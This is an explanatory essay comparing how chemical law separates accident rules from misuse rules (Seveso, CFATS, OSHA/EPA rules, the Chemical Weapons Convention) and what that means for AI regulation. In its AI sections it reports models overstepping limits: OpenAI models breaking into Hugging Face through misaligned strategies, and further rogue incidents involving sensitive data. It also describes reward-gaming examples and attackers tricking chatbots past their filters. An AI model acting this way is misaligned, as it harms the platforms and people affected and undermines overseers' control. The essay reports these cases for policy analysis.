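# Should accidents and deliberate misuse be regulated separately? Chemical law and the choice facing AI governance

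## What it means to separate accident rules from misuse rules

European and American law mostly uses two separate sets of rules for dangerous chemicals. An accident regime aims to prevent and limit harm that nobody intended, such as a fire in a badly kept warehouse or a leak from a worn valve. A misuse regime, often called a security regime, aims to prevent deliberate harm through theft, diversion, sabotage or attack. The European Union's main accident law is the Seveso Directive. In the United States, a security programme called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) ran from 2007 until its authority expired in July 2023, alongside older accident rules that other agencies enforced.

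Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence face the same choice. An AI model can cause damage that neither its developer nor its user wanted, and a person can deliberately cause damage with a model that works exactly as designed. Chemical regulators have worked with separate rules for accidents and misuse for decades, so governments can at least study that record.

Ammonium nitrate illustrates much of the difficulty of separating accident rules from misuse rules. Farmers spread it as a fertiliser on pasture, hay, fruit and vegetables. It does not burn by itself, but it makes other fires worse and can detonate in them. People can also turn it into a bomb. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes both dangers in *Chemical Safety* (2014), which it wrote after a fertiliser depot blew up in West, Texas. In 1947, explosions aboard two ships holding thousands of tons of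 ammonium nitrate fertiliser killed more than 500 people in Texas City, Texas. In 1995, a domestic terrorist used the same fertiliser to blow up a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168. Rules to prevent another Texas City and rules to prevent another Oklahoma City would therefore cover the same stores of fertiliser.

### Hazard, accident and misuse

The Seveso Directive, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), defines a hazard as "the intrinsic property of a dangerous substance or physical situation" that could damage health or the environment. By this definition, ammonium nitrate is hazardous before anything happens to it, and the hazard is the same whether a spark ignites it or someone steals it.

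Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses "hazard" differently in her chapter of *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, a 2020 collection edited by Bieder and Pettersen Gould. She defines a hazard as a state of the system that its designers can control and that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In this sense, the hazard to an aircraft is flying too close to a mountain, not the mountain itself. For fertiliser, the hazard would be a heap stored next to something flammable or behind an unlocked door. A regulator can list Seveso's kind of hazard with a weight for each, but finding Leveson's kind requires a study of the site.

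The nearest AI counterpart to a hazard in the Seveso sense is a hazardous capability, meaning something a model can do that could cause large harm, whoever or whatever triggers the harm. The term is less settled in AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), finds the existing literature inconsistent. The paper treats a badly specified goal as an established hazard, then asks whether the literature would count it as one only if the system is also superintelligent and scheming.

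Definitions of an accident differ on whether it can be deliberate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) defines an accident in its safety and security glossary as "any unintended event" with consequences that matter for safety, including operating errors and equipment failures. Leveson defines it as any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, and notes that this includes events with deliberate causes. The Seveso Directive's definition covers a major emission, fire or explosion resulting from "uncontrolled developments" in the running of a site. It does not mention intent, so a fire set by an arsonist would seem to fit about as well as one caused by an electrician's mistake. The IAEA's narrower definition is more useful for comparing regimes, because Leveson's decides by definition whether accidents and misuse belong together. Misuse then means deliberate harm,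 whether someone attacks a hazardous thing or takes it away to harm people elsewhere.

In industries that distinguish the two words, safety means protection against accidents and security means protection against malicious acts. Many languages use one word for both, and Spiekermann notes that German has *Sicherheit* and Spanish has *seguridad*. The English-language literature usually separates the two by intent, but Bieder and Pettersen Gould also record another distinction, in which safety means that a system does not harm its surroundings and security means that the surroundings do not harm the system. This second distinction fits ammonium nitrate poorly, because a stolen load can destroy a building in another city while leaving the depot untouched.

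Jore (2017) argues in *The Conceptual and Scientific Demarcation of Security in Contrast to Safety* that intent alone cannot separate safety from security, because intentional acts matter in safety research too. A worker who skips an inspection to get home early does so on purpose, but wishes nobody harm. Jore would therefore use malice to distinguish the two fields. For most purposes intent and malice give the same division, and "intent" below means intent to cause harm.

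A regulator should care about intent even when an accident and an attack do the same damage, mainly because an attacker adapts to safeguards. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives an example from communications. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver can detect whether noise on the line has garbled it. But a person who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a secret key to guard against tampering.

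### The same two dangers in AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, separates misuse, "where actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm", from malfunctions, where systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. It has another category for broader effects on society, such as those on jobs, and warns that the categories overlap. A criminal who clones an executive's voice to get a payment approved is misusing a model, even if the model is working perfectly.

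Malfunctions range from simple errors, such as citing an article that does not exist, to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and user did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that shows how misalignment can arise. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot, because it had learned to go there rather than to collect the coin.

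Misalignment can look much more like a crime than that. In 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models, chiefly one it had kept for internal research, had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reported further cases that October involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI flagged two of them as critical, months after they happened. These are accidents by the definitions above because no person meant the harm, though it is disputed whether anyone can establish what a model intends.

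People in the field use "AI safety" for both accidents and deliberate misuse, which Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe as a drift from the word's meaning in safety science. Lin and colleagues would restore the older distinction, using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for resilience against intentional attacks on an AI system. Under their definitions, misuse can involve either kind of failure. It is a safety failure when a patient relies on a chatbot's wrong medical answer, and a security failure when an attacker tricks the chatbot into bypassing its filters.

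A fraudster who asks an AI system an ordinary question and gets an ordinary answer is hard to place under either accident rules or misuse rules, having attacked nothing but perhaps going on to do a lot of harm with the answer. The equivalent in chemical law is a customer who buys fertiliser with a false story. Misuse rules for both chemicals and AI have to cover such customers as well as saboteurs.

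### Five questions in one

"Separate or combined?" sounds like a single choice. It is at least five, because a government can join or split each of the following without doing the same to the rest:

1. The list: which substances, sites or models do the rules cover, and from what amount?
2. The analysis: how does anyone work out what could go wrong?
3. The safeguards: what must the operator do about it?
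4. Publication: who may know what is there and what could happen?
5. The regulator: which office writes the rules and inspects?

Regulators often separate accident rules from misuse rules in some respects but not others. The IAEA, for example, handles both safety and security and has one glossary for them, but until recently it developed its safety standards and its security guidance separately, and it published them in different series.

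Imagine a depot in a Texas town that sells fertiliser to local farmers in 2014, the year of GAO's review. It keeps forty tons of ammonium nitrate loose in a bin and another half ton in bulk bags by the door.

The first difference is in which chemicals each set of rules covers, and in what amounts. The two main federal accident programmes, the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program and the Process Safety Management standard of OSHA, the workplace safety agency, did not cover ammonium nitrate. OSHA's older storage rules did, from 1,000 pounds. A right-to-know law required sites with 10,000 pounds or more to report to state and local authorities, but exempted fertiliser that a retailer held for sale to the final customer. The Department of Homeland Security's CFATS programme set a threshold of 2,000 pounds for ammonium nitrate fertiliser and counted only what was in transport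 packaging, because it was meant to prevent theft.

So the forty tons in the bin did not count under CFATS, and the half ton in bags was below the threshold. If the manager had bagged one more ton from the bin, the depot would have crossed the threshold, even though the total amount of fertiliser on site was the same. This is a fairly sensible way to measure what a thief can load onto a truck, but an absurd way to measure what might explode in a fire. A joint list could cover both risks, since one entry can carry two thresholds. CFATS did this for the grade of ammonium nitrate more common in explosives, with a threshold of 400 pounds for theft and 5,000 pounds for a release on site.

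To analyse the risk, a fire engineer at the depot would ask what could ignite near the bin and how far a blast would reach, and would look up earlier fires. A security analyst would ask who might want the fertiliser and how they might get it. Peter Blokland and Genserik Reniers, in their chapter for Bieder and Pettersen Gould, explain that the methods differ because unintended events recur in similar forms, so analysts can use statistics, while opponents keep inventing new tactics, which makes old statistics a poor guide and game theory a better tool. Menon and Vidalis, writing on conflicts between safety and cybersecurity, add that the two fields apply different criteria for acceptable risk.

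Leveson thinks one analysis can cover both accidents and misuse. Her example is an operator who leaves a valve open because he believes it is already closed. Whether a broken sensor misled him or an intruder fed him a false reading, the analyst traces the same path to the same loss and only has to add the intruder to the possible causes. At the depot, the analyst would list arson alongside faulty wiring as a possible cause of a fire in the bin. Theft fits less easily, because nothing at the depot physically goes wrong. A joint analysis would cover theft only if someone had listed "fertiliser leaves with the wrong person" as a loss to prevent.

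Accident rules and misuse rules also tend to require different safeguards. OSHA's rules limited bagged piles to 20 feet in height, required aisles between them, and called for a firewall or a separate building to keep the fertiliser away from flammable goods. None of this would hinder a buyer with forged papers, but locks, customer checks and the sales records that Texas law required might. Some measures serve both purposes. Keeping less fertiliser at a depot, for example, leaves less to burn and less to steal. Other measures can conflict, as when a locked gate that delays a thief also delays the fire engine. Partly for this reason, the IAEA asks for integrated design, so that neither kind of measure compromises the other.

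The depot's neighbours have an interest in publishing what it stores, while its guards have an interest in keeping that secret. People who live next door, and especially the volunteer fire crew, have good reason to want to know about the forty tons, but so does a bomber. Bieder and Pettersen Gould observe that safety research aims for as much openness as possible while security research may demand confidentiality, and World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* describes similar restrictions on information in nuclear security. The right-to-know law Congress passed in 1986 amounted to a compromise. Anyone could ask in writing about a particular facility that might hold ammonium nitrate, but the public could not get a list of all such facilities in a state.

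Accidents and misuse can also have different regulators. At the depot, OSHA was responsible for the workers, the Environmental Protection Agency for the people and land nearby, and Homeland Security for preventing theft and attack. State and local offices also had roles. OSHA did not receive Homeland Security's data on who held ammonium nitrate, although Homeland Security officials told GAO that they knew of nothing that prohibited sharing it. In aviation, according to Bieder and Pettersen Gould, the European and French safety authorities have been taking on security as well, but a single authority can still apply separate rules to each.

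The same questions apply to an AI developer as to the depot. The list would cover models instead of chemicals. The analysis may test whether a model misbehaves unprompted, or how much it would help somebody who meant harm. For safeguards, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out different measures depending on intent. It lists customer checks, disruption of malicious uses and stronger model security for deliberate harm, and better accountability and analysis of past failures for unintended harm. Publishing a model's weaknesses may help other developers fix similar ones, but it may also help attackers exploit them. Somebody also has to decide whether the reports should go to one office or two.

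There are three ways to regulate accidents and misuse. Separate regimes keep them apart on most or all of the five questions. A single regime joins them on all five, with one set of duties and one regulator. A shared core uses one register and one reporting channel for both but keeps the duties separate.

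## How chemical law came to have two branches

Rules to prevent accidents at chemical plants are older than rules to prevent attacks on them, by about twenty years in the United States. When the attacks of September 2001 made governments worry about terrorists, regulators already had lists of dangerous substances, inspectors and reporting forms, all designed for leaks and explosions. Extending these to deliberate harm was an obvious option, but the US Congress eventually set up a separate programme in a different department. The EU left its accident law largely unchanged and wrote new rules on who may buy the ingredients of a bomb.

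### Accident law came first

*The Seveso II Directive* (Wettig and Porter, 1999) traces the European law to two accidents in the 1970s. In 1974, an explosion destroyed a plant at Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. Two years later, a runaway reaction at a plant in Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin. Nobody died immediately, but the cloud contaminated about ten square miles, more than 600 people had to leave their homes, and doctors treated as many as 2,000 for dioxin poisoning. The first Seveso Directive followed in 1982, after almost three years of negotiation.

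Later accidents led lawmakers to widen the law. In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,500 people by Wettig and Porter's count (the company blamed sabotage). In 1986 water used to fight a warehouse fire in Basel washed pesticides and mercury into the Rhine and killed half a million fish. Amendments in 1987 and 1988 brought more storage under the directive.

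The second directive, in 1996, closed a loophole. The first had applied to individual installations, so a company could escape it by dividing its stock into smaller units. The second applied to the total stock on a site. It also required companies to show how they managed safety, because management failings had played a significant part in over 90 per cent of the EU's accidents since 1982.

Three more disasters led to an amendment in 2003: an explosion at a fireworks depot in Enschede, a cyanide spill from a mine at Baia Mare and an explosion at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse (Laurent, Pey and colleagues, 2021, *A critical perspective on the implementation of the EU Council Seveso Directives*). The amendment extended the directive to some mining work, to more explosives and to more stores of ammonium nitrate. The current directive, the third, dates from 2012 and uses the EU's newer system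 for classifying chemicals.

Bhopal also alarmed the US Congress. *Chemical Plant Security* (Schierow, 2003), a briefing for its members, describes the two laws that followed. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 required states to set up emergency commissions and local planning committees to receive companies' chemical reports, but it did not require anyone to make a plant safer. Congress went further in 1990, after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had collected data on chemical accidents across the country. It amended the Clean Air Act to require OSHA and EPA to write prevention rules. OSHA issued its Process Safety Management standard (PSM) in 1992, and EPA issued its Risk Management Program (RMP) in 1996. The United States had therefore divided accident law between OSHA, for workers, and EPA, for the plants' neighbours, before anyone proposed a separate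 law for attacks.

### Why attacks got a law of their own

After September 2001, EPA looked like the natural agency to protect chemical plants from terrorists. About 15,000 sites had to file risk plans with it, and according to those plans, a worst-case release at any of 123 sites could expose more than a million people to toxic gas. In July 2002 the White House named EPA the lead agency for the chemical industry. According to Schierow, EPA officials were considering changes to the accident rules that would cover computer security, background checks and inventory control, as well as safer processes. In October 2002 EPA's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, announced that the agency would not pursue security regulations, because it feared the industry would sue.

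The lawsuit would have depended largely on the meaning of "accidental". The 1990 amendments gave EPA power over accidental releases, which they define as unanticipated emissions into the air. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003) notes that a plant's operator does not anticipate a terrorist attack, so EPA could arguably require plants to prepare for one. But the attacker does anticipate the release, so it might not count as accidental. The amendments also tied the operator's general duty to run a safe plant to a similar duty in OSHA's statute, and the Department of Labor did not think that duty covered terrorism. GAO concluded that EPA could reasonably claim the power, but that opponents could challenge it.

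The wording is a documented reason why EPA held back. It does not explain why Congress chose another agency, since Congress could have changed the wording. Two Senate bills from early 2003, neither of which became law, would have put EPA in charge, in consultation with the new Department of Homeland Security, and required high-priority plants to study their hazards and their vulnerability to attack together.

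Many of those involved preferred Homeland Security to EPA. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce questioned EPA's authority and wanted Homeland Security to do the vulnerability assessments. The chemical industry also strongly favoured Homeland Security, and Whitman came to agree. Schierow's briefing records these preferences, but the industry's motive is inferred. Environmental groups had been pressing EPA to require inherently safer design, which means reducing a hazard at its source by holding less of a chemical or replacing it. Companies may well have expected a security department to ask for fences and leave their processes alone.

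An environmental agency could in principle have regulated security at chemical plants. In 2002 Congress required community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their vulnerability to terrorist attack and send a copy of the assessment to EPA. Because of that statute, EPA collected from waterworks the kind of information about intruders that it supposedly lacked the authority to request from a chlorine manufacturer.

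Another objection, which the Justice Department raised with GAO, was that the Clean Air Act did not do enough to keep sensitive information from terrorists. The Act had made risk plans public, and in the late 1990s EPA intended to put them online, including the estimates of how far a toxic cloud would spread. In 1999 Congress passed a law exempting those estimates from freedom-of-information requests, and the rules under it moved the most sensitive ones to supervised reading rooms. This is good evidence that officials worried about keeping the information secret. But the 1999 law also shows that Congress could add secrecy to an accident regime, so the need for secrecy is a weaker reason for building a second regime.

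A more theoretical explanation is that accidents and attacks call for different methods, because statistics suit accidents but not opponents who adapt. Schierow adds that terrorists had rarely attacked chemical plants, so analysts had little past experience to go on. The Department of Homeland Security later argued that security measures should vary between sites, so that each one presents "a new and unique problem for an adversary to solve". An accident inspector would normally want sites to use the same measures, since a relief valve that works well at one plant will usually work well at the next.

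Even so, analysts combined the two methods at the time. The Justice Department and Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, published a method for assessing a plant's exposure to attack. It started with the plant's chemicals and operating practices, much as an accident study would. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineers' body concerned with accidents, published another. The difference between the two methods is well documented, but the claim that it caused the split is mostly inference.

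The most familiar explanation, that different disasters produced different laws, explains the timing of the two branches well but their separation less well. Seveso and Bhopal led to accident rules, and September 2001 led to security rules. But after Basel and again after Toulouse, European legislators amended the law they had, so a disaster can create a need for new rules without determining whether they belong in a separate law.

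The record for Europe is thinner. Wettig and Porter note that the 1996 directive rested on the environmental part of the treaty, and environment officials in Brussels are still responsible for it, while terrorism was a matter for interior ministries. Villani (2022), in *Regional Perspective*, writes that governments traditionally saw terrorism as a domestic security matter until attacks in the early 2000s prompted the EU to act. It is reasonable to infer that Seveso's drafters left attacks to somebody else, but this is only an inference. The environmental basis did not rule out covering attacks, however. It lets member states impose stricter duties than the EU does, and Germany's rules include deliberate acts.

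On this evidence, the American split owed more to litigation risk and a preference for one department over another than to any finding that accidents and attacks need separate laws. The split is therefore poor evidence that two branches work better, whether for chemicals or for AI.

### How the Seveso Directive works

Annex I of the directive lists 48 named entries, such as chlorine and hydrogen, and 21 broader categories, such as flammable gases, for everything else. Most entries have two threshold quantities. A site that reaches the lower one becomes a lower-tier establishment with basic duties, and a site that reaches the upper one becomes an upper-tier establishment with many more. For chlorine, the thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes. According to the European Commission, the EU had 11,059 such sites in 2022, about 43 per cent of them upper-tier.

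Ammonium nitrate has four entries, because its tendency to explode depends on its purity and on what else is in the mixture. The European Parliament and Council set these thresholds:

| Type of ammonium nitrate | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Compound fertiliser that can keep decomposing by itself once heated | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Fertiliser grade, with a higher nitrogen content | 1,250 | 5,000 |
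| Technical grade, including strong solutions | 350 | 2,500 |
| Rejected or returned material, and fertiliser that fails a detonation test | 10 | 50 |

The same fertiliser can therefore move between entries. If a customer returns a load because it no longer meets the specification, the load counts towards a threshold of 10 tonnes instead of 1,250. The forty tons in the imaginary Texas depot would be far below the lower-tier threshold as ordinary fertiliser, but above it as rejected material.

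A company cannot avoid the directive by holding a little less than the threshold of several substances. If a site holds quantities $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ of substances whose thresholds are $Q_1, Q_2, \ldots$, the directive applies when

$$\frac{q_1}{Q_1} + \frac{q_2}{Q_2} + \cdots \geq 1.$$

Suppose a site has 700 tonnes of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate and 160 tonnes of technical grade. Neither reaches its lower threshold, but 700/1,250 plus 160/350 is about 1.02, which is above 1, so the site is lower-tier. With the upper thresholds the sum is about 0.2, so it is not upper-tier. The operator does this calculation separately for dangers to health, for fire and explosion, and for dangers to the environment, so that a poison and an explosive are not counted as one larger hazard. Amounts of 2 per cent of the threshold or less do not count if they are stored where they could not set off a major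 accident elsewhere on the site.

Every operator above the lower threshold must notify the authorities of what is on the site, how much of it there is and what lies nearby. Wettig and Porter describe the principle as making it illegal to hold large quantities in secret from the regulator. Each operator must also write a major-accident prevention policy, which sets out the company's aims and how it intends to control its hazards. The general duty behind these requirements is to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. *The EU Seveso Directive*, an overview by the Major Accident Hazards Bureau, the Commission's technical office for the subject, calls this duty the law's single performance standard.

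Upper-tier operators must prove in a safety report that they meet this requirement. The report has to show that the operator has identified its possible major accidents, taken the necessary measures against them, and designed and maintained its equipment to be safe enough. The operator of a new plant sends the report to the regulator a reasonable time before construction or operation. The regulator must examine it and send back its conclusions, and Article 10 of the 2012 directive refers to the regulator's power to prohibit the plant from operating. The operator reviews the report at least every five years and after a major accident. The burden of proof lies with the operator, so an inspector does not have to find a fault first.

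Which causes of an accident must the report consider? Annex II requires the operator to describe what could trigger each accident scenario, whether the cause lies inside or outside the plant. It then names three kinds of cause "in particular":

- operational causes, which would include a failed pump or an operator's mistake;
- external causes, such as an explosion at a neighbouring site that spreads in a domino effect;
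- natural causes, for example earthquakes or floods.

Deliberate acts are not among the causes that the annex names. But the words "in particular" mean that the list is not complete, and an arsonist who breaks in is clearly an external cause. So the annex allows a regulator to ask about sabotage but does not require it to. An operator could write a thorough report on floods, corrosion and the tank farm next door, leave out intruders, and still cover every named cause.

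Other duties deal with what happens if prevention fails. An upper-tier operator writes an internal emergency plan for the site and gives the local authorities the information they need to write an external plan for the surrounding area. The authorities must consider accident risks when they decide where to allow new plants, or new homes near existing plants. The public can find out a site's name, what it does, which dangerous substances it holds and how to behave in an accident. For upper-tier sites, the public can also get a summary of the main accident scenarios and the measures against them. Inspectors must visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless the authority has drawn up an inspection programme based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards.

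Governments report serious accidents to the Commission so that others can learn from them. One death is enough to require a report, as is a fire, explosion or leak involving at least 5 per cent of the upper threshold. Whether an event must be reported depends on its size and consequences, not on anyone's intentions.

After forty years, it is still hard to say whether all this has made plants safer. The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) finds that plants throughout Europe now operate more safely. Laurent and colleagues, who are process safety specialists, say that accidents have not become fewer or less severe, and that the directives' effect is difficult to determine. Counts of reported accidents are weak evidence for either view. According to the Major Accident Hazards Bureau, reports doubled between 2009 and 2010, and it seems unlikely that the danger itself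 doubled in a year.

### How the American accident rules work

PSM and RMP apply to processes that involve listed chemicals above threshold quantities. PSM's central requirement is a process hazard analysis. The company goes through each step of a process, asks what could go wrong, lists the controls that should prevent it, and considers what would happen to workers if those controls failed. It must then act on the findings, for instance by storing less of a chemical, fitting an automatic shutdown system or using stronger pipes.

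EPA modelled RMP on PSM but extended it to cover effects outside the site. In 2003 it covered 140 toxic and flammable chemicals, and EPA has revised the rules more than once since 2017. An operator must estimate the consequences of a worst-case release, run a prevention programme that includes maintenance and training, prepare for emergencies, and send EPA a plan that summarises all three. The Clean Air Act also imposes a general duty on anyone who handles extremely hazardous substances to identify the hazards and run a safe facility. This duty has no threshold quantity, so it applies to some sites that RMP does not cover, but EPA has no detailed standards for what it requires.

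RMP's worst case shows how an accident analysis can underestimate an attack. The operator assumes that the largest single vessel or pipe loses all its contents. This is quite pessimistic for an accident, since separate tanks rarely burst at the same moment by chance, but an attacker with several explosive charges could burst them together. GAO warned in 2003 that such an attack might release more than the official worst case.

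Most of the American rules' requirements for plants resemble Seveso's, but the regulator checked less. EPA had reviewed only 15 per cent of the submitted plans by September 2001, according to Schierow, whereas a European authority must examine every safety report.

### Rules about purpose

On the security side, the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, before the September 2001 attacks, and it has little to do with guarding plants. Under its "general purpose criterion", any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore lawfully hold chlorine that would be a chemical weapon if someone put it in a bomb. This is close to the reverse of the Seveso approach, which starts from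 a substance's properties and quantity and hardly considers its intended use.

Purposes are hard to inspect, so the Convention also has three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and no country may hold more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk but that armies have used or could use as weapons. One of them is phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics. Governments must declare plants that produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague can visit those that produce more than 200 tonnes.

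Phosgene is also on Seveso's list, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.75 tonnes. These are far below the Convention's 30 tonnes partly because the two regimes measure different things. Seveso's thresholds apply to the amount a site might hold at one time, because that is what can escape. The Convention's threshold applies to a year's production, which makes sense if the worry is a government quietly building up an arsenal. A plant might therefore fall under one regime, both or neither, depending on how it runs.

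The Convention binds governments, which must pass laws that prohibit people on their territory from making or using chemical weapons. It does not set standards for a plant's locks or guards.

### How CFATS worked

CFATS supplied those standards for chemical plants in the United States. Congress authorised the programme in October 2006 through a section of Homeland Security's annual budget law, which gave the department six months to write the rules. The Department of Homeland Security's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) completed the rules with a list of chemicals. The list initially had 322 chemicals, according to GAO.

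The list's designers assigned each chemical to one or more of three security issues:

- release, for chemicals that could poison, burn or blast people in and around the site if an attacker set them free;
- theft or diversion, for chemicals that someone could take away and turn into a weapon;
- sabotage or contamination, for chemicals that could do serious harm when mixed with other readily available materials.

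Each issue had its own threshold. Arsenic trichloride, for example, had one for release, because it is toxic, and another for theft, because it can be used to make chemical weapons. A site that reached either had to report. The threshold for the warfare agents themselves was 100 grams in total. Seveso's lower tier for fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate starts at nearly 1,400 times the 2,000 pounds that triggered a CFATS report.

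CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, a history by the agency within Homeland Security that later ran the programme, says that a small team at the department drew on other agencies' lists because it had little time. The 2007 rule also took several of EPA's accounting conventions from RMP. Under one of them, a rail tank car counted towards a site's total once it was detached from the locomotive. The security regime therefore shared some of its list and accounting conventions with the accident regime, but had separate inspectors and duties.

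If the manager of the Texas depot had bagged that extra ton of fertiliser, she would have had 60 days to fill in an online survey, called a Top-Screen, about what the site held and how much. CISA would then have decided whether the site was high-risk. If it was, the programme would have covered it and required a security plan. CISA's *CFATS Monthly Statistics* from around January 2021 show that more than 43,000 facilities had submitted a Top-Screen since the programme began, and that the programme covered 3,281 of them at that point, or about one in thirteen.

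High-risk sites fell into four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. They had to assess their vulnerabilities and write a site security plan that met 18 performance standards, covering areas such as the perimeter, access to the site, staff background checks and cybersecurity. Each standard set a required result but let the company choose how to achieve it, so one plant might control access with guards and another with locked cages. Congress forbade the department to reject a plan merely because it lacked a particular measure. Inspectors visited before they approved a plan and returned later to check that the company was following it. CISA could fine a company that refused to report or broke its plan, or order it to stop work.

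Both branches thus regulated plants with similar tools: a list of chemicals with thresholds, tiers, a study of what could go wrong, a plan and an inspection. They differed mainly in what the plan had to achieve. A safety report must show that the plant will not hurt people, while a CFATS plan had to show that an intruder, a thief or a disloyal employee would have trouble using the plant to hurt people.

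The programme, which lapsed in 2023, did not cover some dangerous sites. Congress exempted facilities regulated under certain other security laws, as well as public water systems and wastewater plants, even though water and wastewater made up 18 per cent of the processes covered by RMP in 2003.

### Buyers, critical services and computers in EU law

The EU has no direct counterpart to CFATS. Its main rule against the misuse of ordinary chemicals is Regulation 2019/1148, which deals with buyers of explosives precursors, chemicals that can be turned into homemade bombs. The regulation has applied since February 2021 and replaced a weaker one from 2013.

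The EU's 2019 regulation on explosives precursors prohibits members of the public from buying or possessing certain chemicals above a set concentration, including hydrogen peroxide and ammonium nitrate with a nitrogen content above 16 per cent. Member states may license private buyers for moderate concentrations of some of these chemicals, but not for ammonium nitrate. Farmers and businesses can still buy what they need for their work. Sellers must check a business customer's identity, trade and intended use, and keep the record for 18 months. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours, and businesses must do the same for significant thefts and losses.

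These rules have no tonnage threshold. A single bag can fall under the regulation if its contents are too concentrated and the buyer has no professional reason to want it. Unlike Seveso, the rules also apply after the chemical leaves the site. But they do little to prevent someone from setting fire to a warehouse whose owner bought everything lawfully.

That risk is real in Europe, where an attacker struck a lower-tier Seveso site at Saint-Quentin-Fallavier, France, on 26 June 2015. Gagnaire (2016) cites the attack in *SEVESO sites*, an article on strengthening protection at such sites against malicious acts. Neither of the two EU laws from 2022 that seem relevant covers the physical protection of chemical plants in general.

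The Critical Entities Resilience Directive is the broader of the two in the threats it covers. It requires governments to assess accidents, natural disasters, sabotage and terrorism together, taking Seveso risk assessments into account. Governments had until July 2026 to name the organisations that provide essential services, and those organisations must then carry out similar assessments and protect themselves. Seveso's Annex II does not require this kind of combined analysis. But the directive applies to only eleven sectors, which include energy, health, drinking water and food but not chemical manufacturing. It can apply to an oil refinery or a waterworks that stores chlorine, while an ordinary pesticide factory falls outside it unless national law goes further.

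The cybersecurity directive of the same year, known as NIS2, does list the manufacture, production and distribution of chemicals. It generally applies to companies with at least 50 employees, or with a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed 10 million euros. These companies must report significant incidents and manage the risks to their networks and information systems, including the computers that control valves and reactors. A chemical company may therefore have an EU duty to protect its control room's computers from hackers but no equivalent EU duty to protect its tanks from arson.

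National governments either fill that gap or leave it open. In July 2026, fifty years after the Seveso release, the Commission said it would work to keep the Seveso framework suited to a changing "industrial, environmental and security context", the Italian news agency AgenSIR reported. A future revision could add deliberate acts to the causes in Annex II by inserting a few words.

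## How AI rules divide accidents from misuse today

Lawmakers regulating powerful AI models have mostly not copied chemical law's separation of accidents from misuse. The European Union, California and New York each cover both a terrorist's use of a model and a model's escape from its developer's control in one text, as do the main bills before the US Congress in December 2026. The line between accident and misuse is much sharper in research papers and companies' safety plans than in the statutes.

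### Where the two categories came from

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and five colleagues defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems". The definition covers cases where designers choose the wrong objective, train the system carelessly or make some other technical error. The paper's running example was a cleaning robot, which might switch off its camera if its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess. The paper endorsed work on security but set the subject aside.

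Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might deliberately misuse AI for hacking, drone attacks and propaganda. Its 26 authors included Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both worked on the accident paper. The two categories therefore began largely as a division of labour among researchers who knew each other's work, and neither paper proposed separate laws for them.

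The original definition of an accident was also looser than it looks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes a fuller version, in which an accident happens when a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". Read literally, that could include a chatbot that a fraudster persuades to write scam letters, since its designer did not want that either.

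The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still separates malicious use from malfunctions. More than 100 experts wrote it under a mandate from the governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it lists crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, and unreliable systems and possible loss of control under malfunctions. The malfunctions category therefore covers errors as minor as a wrong answer about train times and failures as serious as a model that nobody can shut down.

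The Hugging Face break-in fits both categories. This overlap matters less in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* than it would in a statute, because the report surveys evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations.

### Britain's safety institute becomes a security institute

The British government founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, and nearly all its examples were misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

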